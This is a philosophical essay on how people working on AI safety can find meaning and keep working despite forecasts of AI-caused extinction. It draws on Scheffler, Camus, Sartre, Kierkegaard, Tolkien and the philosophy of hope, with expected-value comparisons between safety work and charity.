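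In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky explained that he stays sane by refusing to act out the cliché of a man driven mad by doom, by remembering that the end of the world is not about him, and by simply deciding to stay sane. Kaj Sotala, who writes on LessWrong, replied in December 2025 that people also need to know what to do, because someone whose sense of meaning depends on making a mark on a lasting world won't know how to spend her life if the world won't last. Yudkowsky answered, "Base plan: Stay still, die quietly." He added that this was already better than going crazy, and that anyone who thought of a better plan could switch to it.

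This sets a minimum standard of behaviour but doesn't explain why any other plan would be better than staying still. His remark that the end of the world is not about him is more helpful. A person who wants humanity to live, and doesn't much mind whether it remembers her, doesn't need a record. But she still expects humanity to die out, which might make everything else she does seem pointless.

### The last generation

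In his 2012 lectures *The Afterlife*, published in 2013 as *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that many activities would matter less to people if they knew humanity would soon end. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine living out their normal lives, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent to this, even though they would never experience the impact, and that many would lose interest in their work. A cancer researcher, for example, might lose interest because a cure may be decades away and most of its value lies in treating large numbers of people over a long time.

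Grief for children and friends might explain much of this reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. No one has to die early, but humanity will die out. James's characters become so apathetic that the government opens porn shops to keep them interested in sex. Scheffler finds this broadly plausible and expects people to see less point in long-term research, keeping up traditions and writing for future readers. He is less sure about enjoying a novel or a good meal, but suspects that even these pleasures depend partly on seeing our lives as part of a continuing human history.

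Yet people live quite happily knowing that they and everyone they love will die, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. Scheffler concludes that, in one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because we depend on it more for our confidence that other things are worth doing.

He considers the objection that people grow up expecting to die, whereas mass infertility would come as a shock. He doubts that a generation that had always known it was the last would feel any better. He also denies that people would mainly worry about having nobody to look after them in old age, since he thinks they would be just as horrified if robots could look after them.

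### Whether people would recover

Susan Wolf, whose reply appears in the book, accepts that the news would be a shock but thinks people should eventually "snap out of it". *Death and the Afterlife*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains her disagreement with Scheffler through Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own death. Wolf thinks he should still do something useful, because the last generation could create beauty, gain wisdom and help one another. People might also find new things to care about. *How Climate Change Threatens Meaning in Life* (Blog of the APA, 2021) applies her reply to people who can no longer enjoy the outdoors as they used to, and suggests that they may come to value looking after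 each other in their grief.

Harry Frankfurt, in another of the printed replies, argues that people value many activities for their own sake. A painter may find it enormously satisfying to produce a painting even if nobody will be alive to admire it after doomsday. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, answers by imagining Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will swallow the island shortly after his death. Altshuler suspects that most people in that position wouldn't write the reply to Scheffler. They might think philosophy valuable and still be unable to make themselves produce more of it. However, as Altshuler recognises, the island deprives Frankfurt of living readers as well as future ones, and members of the last generation would still have each other as readers.

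In *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, Timmerman imagines Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. While carving it, she learns that humanity has become infertile. Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for her to value the sculpture less, because the same guests will enjoy it just as much. He adds that most people's careers and hobbies are mainly meant to affect people who are already alive. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, likewise thinks people could still lead meaningful lives, though they might come to value different things.

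Scheffler may be right about how people would feel, but Wolf and Timmerman seem right about what they would have reason to do. Mark Johnston raises another problem in his Boston Review piece on Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife*. He compares Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors only as long as new ones keep joining. Humanity will die out some day. If the last generation's activities are worth little because nobody comes after it, then the generation before was working for people whose lives had little value, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, including ours. Scheffler says that people only need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time after their deaths, but he isn't sure that they have a reason for this. It is simpler to accept that some activities are worthwhile even if nobody comes later.

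His comparison with our own deaths is even weaker. Altshuler points out that people choose their projects knowing that they will die, so this knowledge doesn't upset those projects. The right comparison would be with immortals who discover that they are mortal, and their plans would probably collapse too.

Hiller's *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (2023) illustrates a related mistake with a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples does her no serious harm, but if she then loses the oranges she will die. This doesn't show that oranges are more valuable than apples, because she could have lost them in the opposite order. Similarly, people already know they can't live indefinitely, so losing future generations as well may seem catastrophic partly because it would leave them with neither.

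Hiller thinks social scientists should investigate how much people value future generations. Economists have found that people heavily discount benefits to later generations, while psychologists have found evidence that many people, especially later in life, develop a deeper concern for those who will come after them. Hiller cites no study that put Scheffler's scenarios to ordinary people, but the reactions of readers to Yudkowsky's 2022 post are a rough substitute for one. Some despaired and others changed careers to help, which fits Frankfurt's view, summarised in Oxford University Press' *How the Afterlife Matters*, that people would respond in different ways. However, those readers had seen a gloomy forecast, whereas the people in Scheffler's scenarios know for certain that humanity will end. The readers also faced the prospect of dying early themselves, which Scheffler deliberately left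 out of his scenarios.

### Cancer research and safety research

The difference between a gloomy forecast and certainty is crucial for AI safety. A safety researcher tries to make humanity's survival more likely, whereas a cancer researcher depends on that survival for the long-term benefits of her work without making it more likely. Scheffler says humanity's survival would still matter to people who knew it wouldn't happen, and would be one of the few things whose importance didn't depend on there being a future. He also calls it good fortune that, although we can't survive our own deaths, we can help humanity survive them.

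Suppose a cancer cure would be equally valuable in any world where humanity survives. If the chance of survival falls from 90% to 10%, the cure's expected value falls to a ninth. Safety work that adds one bit, doubling the odds of survival, raises the chance of survival by 4.7 percentage points if it starts at 90% and by 8.2 points if it starts at 10%, so the work is worth more at 10%. At 1%, the cure is worth a ninetieth of what it was at 90%, while the safety work still adds about one percentage point, or a fifth of what it added at 90%. Below that, both fall roughly in proportion to the chance of survival, but neither becomes worthless while there is any chance.

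The exception is a chance that rests entirely on superintelligence turning out to be harmless whatever anybody does, because safety work can't change it.

### When one person's share is close to zero

Even if the field can raise the chance of survival, a single researcher may add almost nothing to it. In the earlier example of forty projects, hers had a 5% chance of working but only a 0.7% chance of making the difference. In the other 4.3% of cases, at least one other project also works, so she has helped build something that was enough to save everyone, although they would have survived without her. Many people would find meaning in this, just as a member of a lifeboat crew can be proud of a rescue that would have succeeded with one fewer rower.

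Pride in taking part is a poor guide to choosing a job, because someone could feel just as proud of joining a project that already had too many people. That pride, like the comfort of having done one's best, should come after the choice.

If her contribution is exactly zero, for example because nobody will ever use her method, the chance that humanity might survive doesn't make her work matter. She is in the same position as the cancer researcher waiting for the asteroid. She should look for a better project, or for a reason to work that doesn't depend on survival.

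### Value already lived

Sabien argues that a later loss does not cancel the good that came before it. His example is Afghanistan, which the United States occupied for nearly two decades. After American forces withdrew in August 2021, the Taliban quickly took over and reversed almost all the progress women had made. Critics complained that America had spent trillions of dollars and lost thousands of lives, only for the Taliban to return to power. Sabien replies that for those twenty years girls went to school, and many went on to college. He takes no position on whether the occupation was worth the money and lives, but he insists that those better years happened. Even if everyone died tomorrow, he writes, his life today would not be a total loss.

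This seems right, and Thomas Nagel supports it in his essay on the absurd, where he remarks that an absurd life would still be absurd if it lasted for ever. But the point helps a teacher more than a safety researcher. A day at school can be good in itself, whereas people write papers on detecting deceptive AI systems to prevent harm later, not to give readers a pleasant afternoon. If such a system kills everyone anyway, the only good to come of the paper may be the pleasure of writing it, the company of colleagues and the interest of the ideas.

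Safety work that eventually fails might still prevent a smaller accident or postpone the catastrophe. With 8.2 billion people alive, a one-year delay adds about 8.2 billion years of life in total, and a one-day delay adds more than 22 million. Someone who accepts Sabien's argument should therefore see a treaty that holds for five years and then collapses as a great achievement. The same treaty would earn no dignity under Yudkowsky's measure unless it also improved the odds of survival.

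Extinction would still be a reason for grief, even for people who had led good lives. Timmerman imagines scientists who expect intelligent life to appear on a distant planet and flourish for hundreds of millions of years, and then learn that a black hole will destroy the planet first. Nobody who exists is worse off, but he thinks some sorrow would be fitting, because the universe will contain far less good than people had reason to expect.

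### Civilizational hospice

If the years people actually live are what count, improving the remaining ones may seem better than struggling for more. A LessWrong commenter drew this conclusion from Yudkowsky's forecast, without saying whether they believed it. Patients with several terminal illnesses often stop seeking a cure and enter a hospice, where staff keep them as comfortable as possible. The commenter proposed a "civilizational hospice" that would do the same for humanity by paying for things such as malaria prevention. If nothing can reduce the risk of extinction, preventing a few malaria deaths may be the most valuable thing a donor does all year.

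If doom were certain, this would be good advice. Even Scheffler thinks that relieving severe pain would still matter in the last generation. The commenter also recognised that delaying dangerous AI by a year would be worth a lot, and wanted the work to shift to hospice care once further delay became intractable, or possibly a little earlier.

If doom is only likely, though, safety work can do more good than donations even with a very small chance of success. Suppose a donor can save 100 children from malaria, each of whom would live another 60 years if there were no catastrophe. If there is a 90% chance that everyone will die in ten years, each child can expect only 15 more years, so the donor adds 1,500 years of life. Preventing the catastrophe would give 8.2 billion people perhaps 30 more years each, or 246 billion years. A safety career therefore does more good than the donations if its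 chance of preventing the catastrophe is better than one in 164 million.

The more pessimistic version of the microdoom model still gave one career a chance of about one in 17 million, nearly ten times the chance required. But that estimate is a guess, and someone who thinks it is at least ten times too high could reasonably choose to work on malaria instead.

The comparison with medicine also has limits. Doctors who recommend a hospice normally expect death within about six months and have seen many patients with the same disease, but nobody has seen AI destroy a civilisation. A patient who unexpectedly improves can go back to treatment, but researchers who leave AI safety for five years may return too late.

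The commenter took the idea to a much darker conclusion, partly as a joke. If AI might fill the universe with something worse than extinction, a "clean" death could mean encouraging other catastrophes to happen first. Encouraging them would destroy whatever chance humanity has left because of a forecast that may be wrong. Unlike hospice care, it would also kill billions of people without their consent.

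The commenter's advice about despair is better, and it doesn't require anyone to stop working on safety. Many people, religious and secular, have believed the end was coming and still enjoyed their lives.

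## Acting without expecting to win: absurdist and existentialist answers

The French writer Albert Camus wrote *The Myth of Sisyphus* in 1940, the year Germany conquered France. He asked whether people who find no meaning in life have a reason not to kill themselves, and concluded that they can live fully without any hope. An AI safety researcher doesn't doubt that humanity's survival would mean something, but she too has to explain why she goes on with work she expects to fail.

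### Camus's absurd

People want the world to make sense but find no answer in it. Camus (1955), in *The Myth Of Sisyphus And Other Essays*, calls this clash the absurd. His clearest example is a man who attacks a group of machine guns with only a sword. The absurdity lies in the gap between what he intends and what he will meet, rather than in the man or the guns alone, and it grows as the gap widens.

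Camus rejects any response to the absurd that removes either the person asking for meaning or the world's silence, because the absurd depends on both. Suicide removes the person, while religious faith, which he calls a leap and "philosophical suicide", removes the silence by declaring that God is behind it. He also treats hope as an evasion, whether people hope for an afterlife or live for a great idea that is supposed to give their lives meaning.

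The response Camus accepts is revolt. A person in revolt knows that she will lose but does not consent to losing. Camus insists that living without hope like this has nothing to do with despair. His hero is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a rock up a mountain forever, only to watch it roll back down each time. Sisyphus knows his task will never end as he walks down to fetch the rock. The gods meant this knowledge to torture him, but Camus thinks it makes Sisyphus superior to his fate, and that we must imagine him happy.

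A researcher could learn from this that energy doesn't have to come from expecting success. One of Camus's model characters, a conqueror, says he likes lost causes, though he would rather win. But the essay gives her no reason to choose AI safety over any other pursuit. Camus argues that the absurd makes all experiences equivalent, so what counts is "not the best living but the most living". His other models include a seducer and an actor, and he says a civil servant would do just as well.

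She would also have to avoid telling herself that defeat is certain because revolt seems nobler that way. That would break Camus's rule of living only with what he knew. He knew that he would die, but nobody knows that AI will kill everyone. Camus himself wrote in the essay's 1955 preface that he had moved beyond several of its positions.

### The doctor and the rock

Camus's novel *The Plague*, published seven years later, offers a much better model for her. An epidemic cuts off the Algerian city of Oran, and Dr Bernard Rieux treats patients whom he mostly can't cure. His friend Jean Tarrou remarks that Rieux's victories will never last. Rieux agrees, and calls the plague an unending defeat, but he doesn't see that as a reason to stop. He denies that his work is heroic, and does it because people are ill and he is a doctor.

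Nobody would be better off if Sisyphus's rock stayed on the summit, because the gods chose his task for being pointless. He can't let anyone down by pushing badly, and he has no reason to look for an easier route. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined him carrying up stones that make a beautiful temple, which would give the labour a point without making it lighter. Trying to prevent an AI catastrophe already has a point of this kind, and would still have one if it failed, just as a lifeguard's rescue attempt has a point even if the swimmer drowns.

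Camus wrote in *The Myth of Sisyphus* that the struggle towards the heights is enough to fill a person's heart. That may be true, but a researcher who is fulfilled by the struggle alone has less reason to care whether her work succeeds, and the outcome matters to billions of other people.

In Camus's *The Plague*, Rieux cares a great deal about the victims. He organises isolation wards, gives a colleague's new serum to a dying boy, and works with the volunteer squads that Tarrou sets up. The narrator refuses to praise the volunteers too highly, because joining was merely logical once they saw that fighting the plague was the only way to save lives.

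The early chapters of Camus's *The Plague* are even closer to AI safety. The townspeople don't take precautions because, the narrator says, they "disbelieved in pestilences". At a meeting with the city's Prefect, another doctor asks Dr Rieux whether he is absolutely convinced that the disease is plague. Rieux answers that the name doesn't matter and that it is a question of time. He wants strict measures before the diagnosis is certain, because if they wait until then it may be too late. *A Timeless Fable*, in the Dublin Review of Books, compares the novel with governments' slow response to covid. It recalls Rieux's scorn for the authorities, who at last issue orders "when what's needed is imagination".

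The comparison is limited because Rieux can see his patients, and each one who recovers is a success even if the epidemic goes on. A safety researcher may never meet anyone her work has helped, and if humanity goes extinct, there will be no survivors to count as successes. She can say only that people are in danger, which is harder to feel on an ordinary workday.

Rieux's defeat isn't final, either. The plague recedes when colder weather arrives, as EBSCO's *The Plague by Albert Camus* notes, and the serum starts to work around the same time. Tarrou still dies in the last days of the epidemic, and Rieux warns that the disease never disappears for good. Rieux was right to keep working even without knowing that the plague would recede, and more people were alive when it did because of his work.

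### Sartre and Beauvoir on uncertain projects

Jean-Paul Sartre gave "despair" an unusually mild meaning in a lecture in Paris in October 1945. Sartre (1946) explains in *Existentialism Is a Humanism* that to despair is to rely only on one's own will and on the probabilities that make one's action feasible. If he expects a friend to arrive by train, he counts on the train running on time. He doesn't count on God, progress, or anything else to arrange the world to suit him. His view is less strict than that of Epictetus, who would have put the train among the things that are not up to us.

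Marxists told Sartre that he should rely on people in Russia and China, and on those who would complete the revolution after he died. He replied that he could count on comrades in a group whose movements he knew, but not on strangers, who were free to choose differently. After his death, people might decide to establish fascism, and others might be too cowardly to stop them. He would do whatever was in his power for the cause, and "beyond that, I can count upon nothing". He thought people don't need hope to start work.

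Under this rule, a researcher may count on her colleagues to run the experiment they promised, but not on a government she has never dealt with to slow AI for ten years so that her method can catch up. Sartre's despair therefore rules out counting on most of the unlikely events that would be comforting to believe in. She still has to estimate what strangers will do, though. Someone drafting a treaty depends entirely on strangers to sign it, and can put the chance that they will at 5% without counting on their signatures.

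Sartre gives less help with the choice of what to work on. During the war, a pupil of his had to decide between staying with his mother, who lived only for him, and going to England to join the Free French. Staying would certainly help her, while going might achieve nothing, since he could end up stuck in a Spanish camp or filling in forms in an office. Sartre told him he was free and must choose. A donor torn between malaria prevention and AI safety faces a similar choice between a sure small good and a doubtful large one. No formula can tell a son how much he owes his mother, but the donor is choosing between two ways of saving strangers. Estimates of how many people each option might save, and how likely it is to succeed, would help the donor much more than Sartre's answer.

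Sartre also thought people were the sum of what they did, so he rejected the excuse that circumstances had kept them from using their talents. By his standard, a researcher who says she would have solved alignment with better funding gets no credit for the solution. This makes his view a useful corrective to Sabien's idea of "fabricated options".

Simone de Beauvoir began her 1944 essay *Pyrrhus and Cineas* with an old story about King Pyrrhus, who plans to conquer one country after another and then rest. His adviser Cineas asks why he doesn't rest straight away. Beauvoir answers that people live by taking on projects, and that reaching one goal only gives them a starting point for the next. In her view, Cineas misunderstands what people are like when he asks why anyone should bother with something that will end some day.

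In *The Ethics of Ambiguity*, de Beauvoir (1947) considered projects that may fail and listed the reasons for discouragement, including our ignorance, our weakness as individuals and "the risks of catastrophes to come". She thought people who have really loved or rebelled still know that they need no outside guarantee of their goals, and she quoted the old saying "Do what you must, come what may".

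She is right that a researcher doesn't need a promise of success or a philosophical justification before trying to save people. But conviction can guide only the choice of goal, not the choice of method. A mother can be sure she wants her child to live and still give the child a useless medicine.

### Kierkegaard's two knights

In *Fear and Trembling* (1843), the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard considers the story of Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son Isaac. Kierkegaard contrasts two ways of facing such a loss. One is that of the knight of infinite resignation, who, according to the teaching introduction *Søren Kierkegaard*, gives up what he holds dearest when that is the right thing to do. In another of Kierkegaard's examples, a young man loves a princess he can never marry. He accepts this and finds peace in it, but he still loves her and doesn't pretend that she wasn't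 worth it.

The knight of faith, such as Abraham, gives up just as much but believes that he will get it back in this life, because for God everything is possible. The narrator of Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling* admits that in Abraham's place he would have mounted his horse thinking that all was lost. Some people might find this more sublime than what Abraham did, but the narrator calls it "only a substitute for faith" and says that he would not have loved Isaac as Abraham did.

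Logan Strohl, who writes on LessWrong, brought the knight of infinite resignation into the discussion of AI risk with a comment on Sabien's *A Way To Be Okay*. Resignation of this kind requires a person to have thought about losing everyone she loves and accepted the loss. Sabien's postscript concedes that people should be ready for this resignation. His main advice was to choose a victory condition that bad news can't spoil, which a person can do while still avoiding the thought of that loss.

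When God spared Isaac, Abraham could immediately be glad to have him back. The narrator suspects that he himself would have found this hard, having already said goodbye. A researcher who has resigned herself to extinction may have similar trouble with good news. If a treaty suddenly became possible, she might take longer than others to believe it. MIRI's leaders had mostly dismissed the possibility of a political opening like the one that appeared in 2023, although to their credit they took it when it came.

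Faith would protect her from this, but she can't acquire it just by choosing to. An unbeliever who simply decided that humanity would be saved would be doing what Camus accused Kierkegaard of, wanting to be cured of an illness instead of learning to live with it. She would also be tempted to relax. Kierkegaard's faith at least doesn't commit anyone to a particular plan for saving the world, so it is less harmful than a comforting but improbable assumption.

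### Northern courage

J.R.R. Tolkien, a scholar of Old English before he was a novelist, found a braver version of resignation in the myths of northern Europe. In Norse myth, the gods and their human allies will fight the monsters at the end of the world and lose. Tolkien's 1936 lecture *Beowulf: The Monsters and the Critics* takes up the earlier critic W. P. Ker's observation that these gods are on the right side, though not the winning side, and don't think defeat proves them wrong.

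Ker and Tolkien are surely right that defeat does not refute a cause. If AI wiped out humanity, that would show that AI was stronger, but not whether people deserved to live. Anyone who drops a cause because it is losing has confused its strength with its worth. Defeat can refute a plan, however. If a safety method fails every test, its inventor can't defend it by saying that good causes sometimes lose.

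In a 2023 LessWrong thread about staying calm in the face of AI doom, a reader quoted Tolkien's lines beginning "Heart shall be bolder, harder be purpose", in which courage grows as strength fails. The lines come from *The Homecoming of Beorhtnoth Beorhthelm's Son*, his short verse play about the aftermath of the Battle of Maldon in 991. They adapt a speech that an old warrior makes in the Old English poem about the battle, when the English have already lost.

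Tolkien published the play with an essay on why the English lost. The Vikings were on an island, and the English could hold the causeway that led to it. Beorhtnoth, the English commander, let the Vikings cross so that there could be a proper fight, and he and his household died in it. Tolkien blamed Beorhtnoth's pride and most admired the followers, who had no part in the decision and stayed with their lord anyway.

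Admirers of northern courage in AI safety should read the essay along with the verse. Holding a causeway is dull, and so are export controls, incident reports and arguments about treaty wording. A leader who gave up a year's delay because she preferred to meet the problem in open battle would be repeating Beorhtnoth's mistake, and everyone else would bear the consequences, as his household did.

### Whether irony is enough

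In his 1971 essay *The Absurd*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel called Camus's defiance "romantic and slightly self-pitying". Nagel thought absurdity came from a conflict within people. We take our lives seriously, but we can also step back and see that everything we are serious about is open to doubt. A universe better suited to us wouldn't help, because we could step back from that one too. If nothing matters from the distant point of view, then that fact doesn't matter either, and we can live with a little irony. In *Absurdity, Incongruity and Laughter*, Plant (2009) develops this criticism and argues that humour is a suitable response to absurdity.

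Nagel's charge of self-dramatisation is true of some people who write about AI. Defying the end of the world is enjoyable, and it can take up time that would be better spent on an evaluation. Yudkowsky guards against the same fault by reminding himself that the end of the world isn't about him. The charge wouldn't apply to Rieux, who spends much of the novel refusing to be a hero.

But irony can't replace the work. Nagel was writing about absurdity, which nobody can remove from human life and which does little harm if people leave it alone. An AI catastrophe would kill people, and somebody might be able to prevent it. It makes sense for a researcher to be ironic about herself and serious about the danger, as most people in dangerous jobs probably are already.

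### Being at peace with doom

The 2023 thread where the reader quoted Tolkien was about one person's attempt to live this way. Thinking about doom no longer upset the original poster. He had stopped wanting the doom to go away and stopped grasping for hope, much as a meditation teacher might advise. He had done this without putting doom out of his mind or redefining success in the way Yudkowsky and Sabien recommend. His reasoning about what to do hadn't changed, and he still wanted to contribute as much as he could to preventing the catastrophe.

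At first he wondered whether the calm was a fluke. At the end of April he added that he had regularly felt dejected before discovering the technique and no longer did. This is one person's self-report after a fairly short time, so it shows that the state is possible but gives little evidence about who can reach it.

He compared it to computer games in which the attacks get heavier until the player dies. Nobody can win these games, but plenty of people play hard and enjoy them. He acknowledged that these players can see their progress, because they know how long they survived last time. They can also start again.

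A commenter strongly objected to the suggestion that people might work while believing nothing they did would matter. The commenter argued that dignity, in Yudkowsky's sense, comes from improving the odds and not from trying, and that someone who knows deep down that she has no chance of helping, "not even a 1/10^20 chance", should look for something else to do.

The commenter was right, and even too generous. Counting only people now alive, a one in 10^20 chance of success is worth less than a ten-billionth of a life. Other work becomes more valuable long before the odds fall that low. In the earlier comparison, malaria prevention did so at about one in 164 million. The ability to work calmly on a useless project could keep someone there for years.

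The writer agreed that people should choose the work most likely to help. He had used the hopeless case only as an extreme example, reasoning that anyone who can be at peace without hope can be at peace in a less dire situation. That doesn't follow. Many people find waiting for a diagnosis worse than having one, and a slim chance may likewise be harder to bear than none, because there is still something to lose by making a mistake.

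He ended with a story about a strategy game in which he was losing so badly that he could build only boxes of dirt. He kept playing out of stubbornness, his opponent grew careless, the dirt piled up, and he won. Another player in the comments never concedes either, though he thinks 99 out of 100 such games really are lost. These stories are cheering, but the players had misjudged positions they could still win, so the stories support checking the forecast more than accepting it. Playing on also takes only half an hour, far less than a career.

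On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the same post appeared, a commenter agreed that cool resignation can be healthy and compared it to a samurai going into battle as if already dead. But as a parent, he found righteous fury healthy too. He argued that outrage unites people and stigmatises dangerous technology, while someone who predicts extinction calmly may seem not to believe it. The writer replied that angry arguments make him more sceptical, and that crowds of furious people who didn't understand the reasons would make the cause look bad. Calm probably works better for a researcher, but a campaigner may need some anger, or at least must be able to explain why she isn't angry.

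### Giving up hope and looking for a way to win

Turner's worry about dignity also applies to resignation. People who don't expect to get into the vault may stop looking for ways in. One commenter on the peace post had seen this happen to people who thought they were trying to prevent doom. They had given up but kept working because they were anxious and didn't know what else to do, so they made a show of effort and passed over things that might have helped.

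Whether giving up hope has this effect depends on whether the person still cares about the outcome. Camus's absurd man is indifferent to the future, so it is hard to see why he would look for a better plan. Rieux expects defeat but tries the serum because he wants his patients to live. A person can stop expecting a good outcome, and even stop longing for one hour by hour, and still prefer it. That preference gives her a reason to read a paper that might show her pessimism is wrong.

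She may still need a method, since people rarely search hard for things they don't expect to find. The peace post describes a good one. Its writer liked to imagine a world in which humanity had survived, partly because of something he had done, and then ask what he had been working on. He could do this without believing he lived in that world.

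## Whether hope needs good odds

The writer who was at peace with doom said he had stopped grasping for hope, yet he liked to imagine a world in which humanity had survived. Whether he had really given up hope depends on what hope is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Wanting something and thinking it possible

Most discussions begin with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) calls the standard account. On this account, people hope for something if they want it and believe it is possible but not certain. Someone who knows her friend isn't coming can't hope to see him tonight, and if she knows he is coming, she can only look forward to it. Any probability in between is enough. The philosopher J. P. Day wrote in 1969 that a person who hopes must give the outcome some probability, "however small". Optimism requires more, because an optimist expects things to turn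 out well.

A researcher who wants humanity to survive, and gives it a 5% chance of getting through the next twenty years without an AI catastrophe, has hope by this definition. She would still have hope if she put the chance at one in a million, so hope doesn't need good odds. But this definition counts too many people as hopeful, because many people who say they have lost hope don't mean that they are certain of the worst.

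The philosopher Ariel Meirav's counterexample uses two prisoners from the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. Andy and Red have an equally strong desire to escape and agree about the odds. *Hope and Agency* quotes Red as granting that escape is possible but saying the chance is only one in a thousand, and Andy as granting that the chance is only one in a thousand but saying that escape is possible. Hope sustains Andy, while Red despairs and thinks that hoping would threaten his sanity.

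Milona (2020), in *Philosophy of Hope*, describes a similar pair invented by Adrienne Martin. Alan and Bess have advanced cancer and join a drug trial with less than a 1% chance of curing them. Alan hopes for a cure, but he joined mainly to help future patients. Bess joined because she might be the one in a hundred, and she says this possibility keeps her going.

Two safety researchers could differ in the same way even if both put the chance of success at 5%. According to the philosopher Chignell, nearly all philosophers now agree that hope takes more than a desire and a belief. They disagree about what else it takes.

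### What else hope might take

Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, thinks that hope also requires mental imagery. A fan who would love to see Lana Del Rey and knows that she might play nearby isn't hoping for a concert if it hardly crosses his mind. He has to spend some time imagining it. By this account, the researcher hopes if she sometimes pictures her daughter at forty. The man who was at peace with doom also hopes, whatever he calls it. Bovens adds that imagining an outcome tends to lead people to think about how to reach it, as that man did.

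But imagery doesn't seem to explain the difference between Andy and Red. Milona doubts that Red could lift himself out of despair by fantasising about escape. A despairing researcher might picture her daughter at forty every night and find it the worst part of her day. Chignell suggests that a hopeful person dwells on the outcome as possible, while a despairing person dwells on it as improbable. This fits the two prisoners well, but it doesn't settle which of them the researcher should imitate.

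In *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, Pettit (2004) looks at how people act, and compares hope to precaution. If a builder agrees to do a job for $100,000, a sensible owner plans as if it will cost $110,000, even if she believes the builder. Pettit thinks that in the more substantial kind of hope, people who might lose heart similarly act as if what they want will happen, or has a good chance of happening. He calls this "cognitive resolve". Many of us find a 10% chance of success so depressing that we stop trying properly, which makes success even less likely. Resolve lets us "give success the 10 percent chance it really has". It also keeps us steady when the evidence goes up and down, which would have helped people reading AI forecasts in autumn 2026.

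If the researcher hoped in Pettit's way, she would act as if survival were likely. She might start a ten-year project and pay into a pension. But Milona points out that Bess could hope with all her heart for a cure and still prepare for her death, to spare her family trouble. Similarly, Soares may well hope that humanity survives, although he has stopped saving for retirement. So hope does not require acting as if the outcome were likely.

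People may not always be able to set the odds aside. *Hope and Agency* argues that people can't make themselves hope, and that the builder example misleads because only money is at stake. Someone whose loved one is undergoing a desperate operation is unlikely to ignore the odds and start planning for the recovery.

In *How We Hope*, Martin (2013) proposes that to hope for an outcome is to treat certain plans, feelings and fantasies about it as justified. Two people, Bess and Alan, can agree that the odds are 1% and disagree about whether that is enough to build their plans and moods on. In a review of the book, Stonestreet explains that only evidence should settle the estimate, but what a person does with it depends on her other aims.

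The researcher can therefore consider separately whether her 5% odds justify each activity. They may justify going to work, if the work helps, and daydreaming on the train about the 22nd century, but not promising her daughter that everything will be fine.

Hope is often less deliberate than Martin's account suggests. Stonestreet asks how the account would apply to someone who "can't help hoping", and Milona mentions people who are ashamed to hope that an abusive partner will change. A researcher may likewise feel more hopeful whenever a minister mentions a treaty, even if she thinks this is silly. Martin seems to have explained when hope is reasonable rather than what it is. Knowing when hope is reasonable is more useful to somebody deciding how to live with a 5% chance of success.

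### Resolve and comfortable improbabilities

Pettit's hope looks much like the comfortable improbability that Yudkowsky forbids, since both involve adopting an unlikely assumption to keep going. Pettit denies that his version is self-deception, because people can openly admit that the odds are poor and that they are acting on a more optimistic assumption for practical reasons. But he accepts that they may refuse to listen to a "litany of evidence and fact" because their hope might not survive it. That may be harmless in a patient who has already chosen her treatment, but a safety researcher can't do her job if she won't listen to evidence that her method fails.

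Being honest about the odds doesn't make the assumption safe to plan on. If the builder charges $100,000 after all, the careful owner has $10,000 left over. The hopeful researcher has no such margin. Even if she believes nothing false, acting as if governments will slow AI for ten years may lead her to choose a project that needs the slowdown over a duller one that, by her own estimate, would help more.

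She should therefore use her real estimate to choose the plan and her resolve to carry it out. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of working if she gives it her full effort and 1% if she works half-heartedly. Losing heart would cut her chance of success by four-fifths. She can work wholeheartedly without raising her estimate, because the 5% already assumes full effort.

Pettit compares hope to planning, which suggests when a hopeful person should reconsider the evidence. Someone who has decided to go to the cinema doesn't rethink her decision every ten minutes, but she does if she hears that the cinema has burned down. The researcher could likewise ignore gloomy forecasts between reviews of her project unless they bear directly on her method. At each review, she should consider all of them. She should also give her real estimate of the odds whenever a funder or a government asks for it.

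Her estimate may change, however. Bovens (2021), in *Coping*, warns that people tend to become what they pretend to be. Pascal advised those who couldn't believe in God to attend Mass until belief followed. In the 1950s the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Merrill Carlsmith gave people a boring task and had them tell the next person that it was enjoyable. Those paid little to say this were more likely than the well-paid to claim afterwards that they had enjoyed the task. The usual explanation is that the well-paid could tell themselves they had said it for the money, while the others had to find another reason. Bovens sees the same effect in a person with terminal cancer who makes grand plans for a new house and long trips, and can then reason that a dying person wouldn't do that.

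A researcher who turned down a better salary and acts every day as if humanity will make it also has to justify those choices to herself. People can act on an assumption about a builder's bill without coming to believe it, but they probably need help to do the same over a whole career, about something they desperately want. Before each review, she could write down her estimate of the odds, with the outcome and the period it covers, and compare it with the last one. If it has risen, she should be able to name the evidence that raised it. She could also keep doing a few things that make sense only if the odds are low, as Bess does when she prepares for her death.

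### "There's a chance"

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, from April 2025, Ruby refuses to draw hope from the fact that "there's a chance", which Ruby puts at perhaps 3% or 5%. Ruby accepts only two ways of changing a painful feeling, making one's beliefs truer and changing the world, and rejects believing something nicer or looking away from the problem.

Ruby suspects that some people say the chance of success is 3% but feel that it is much higher. Ruby recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of working. If Yudkowsky is right, most people who work hard at 3% have either found a nearer goal, such as a dignity point, or are fooling themselves.

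In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish says that hope is compatible with long odds. He has "detached" his "grimometer" because it wasn't helping him.

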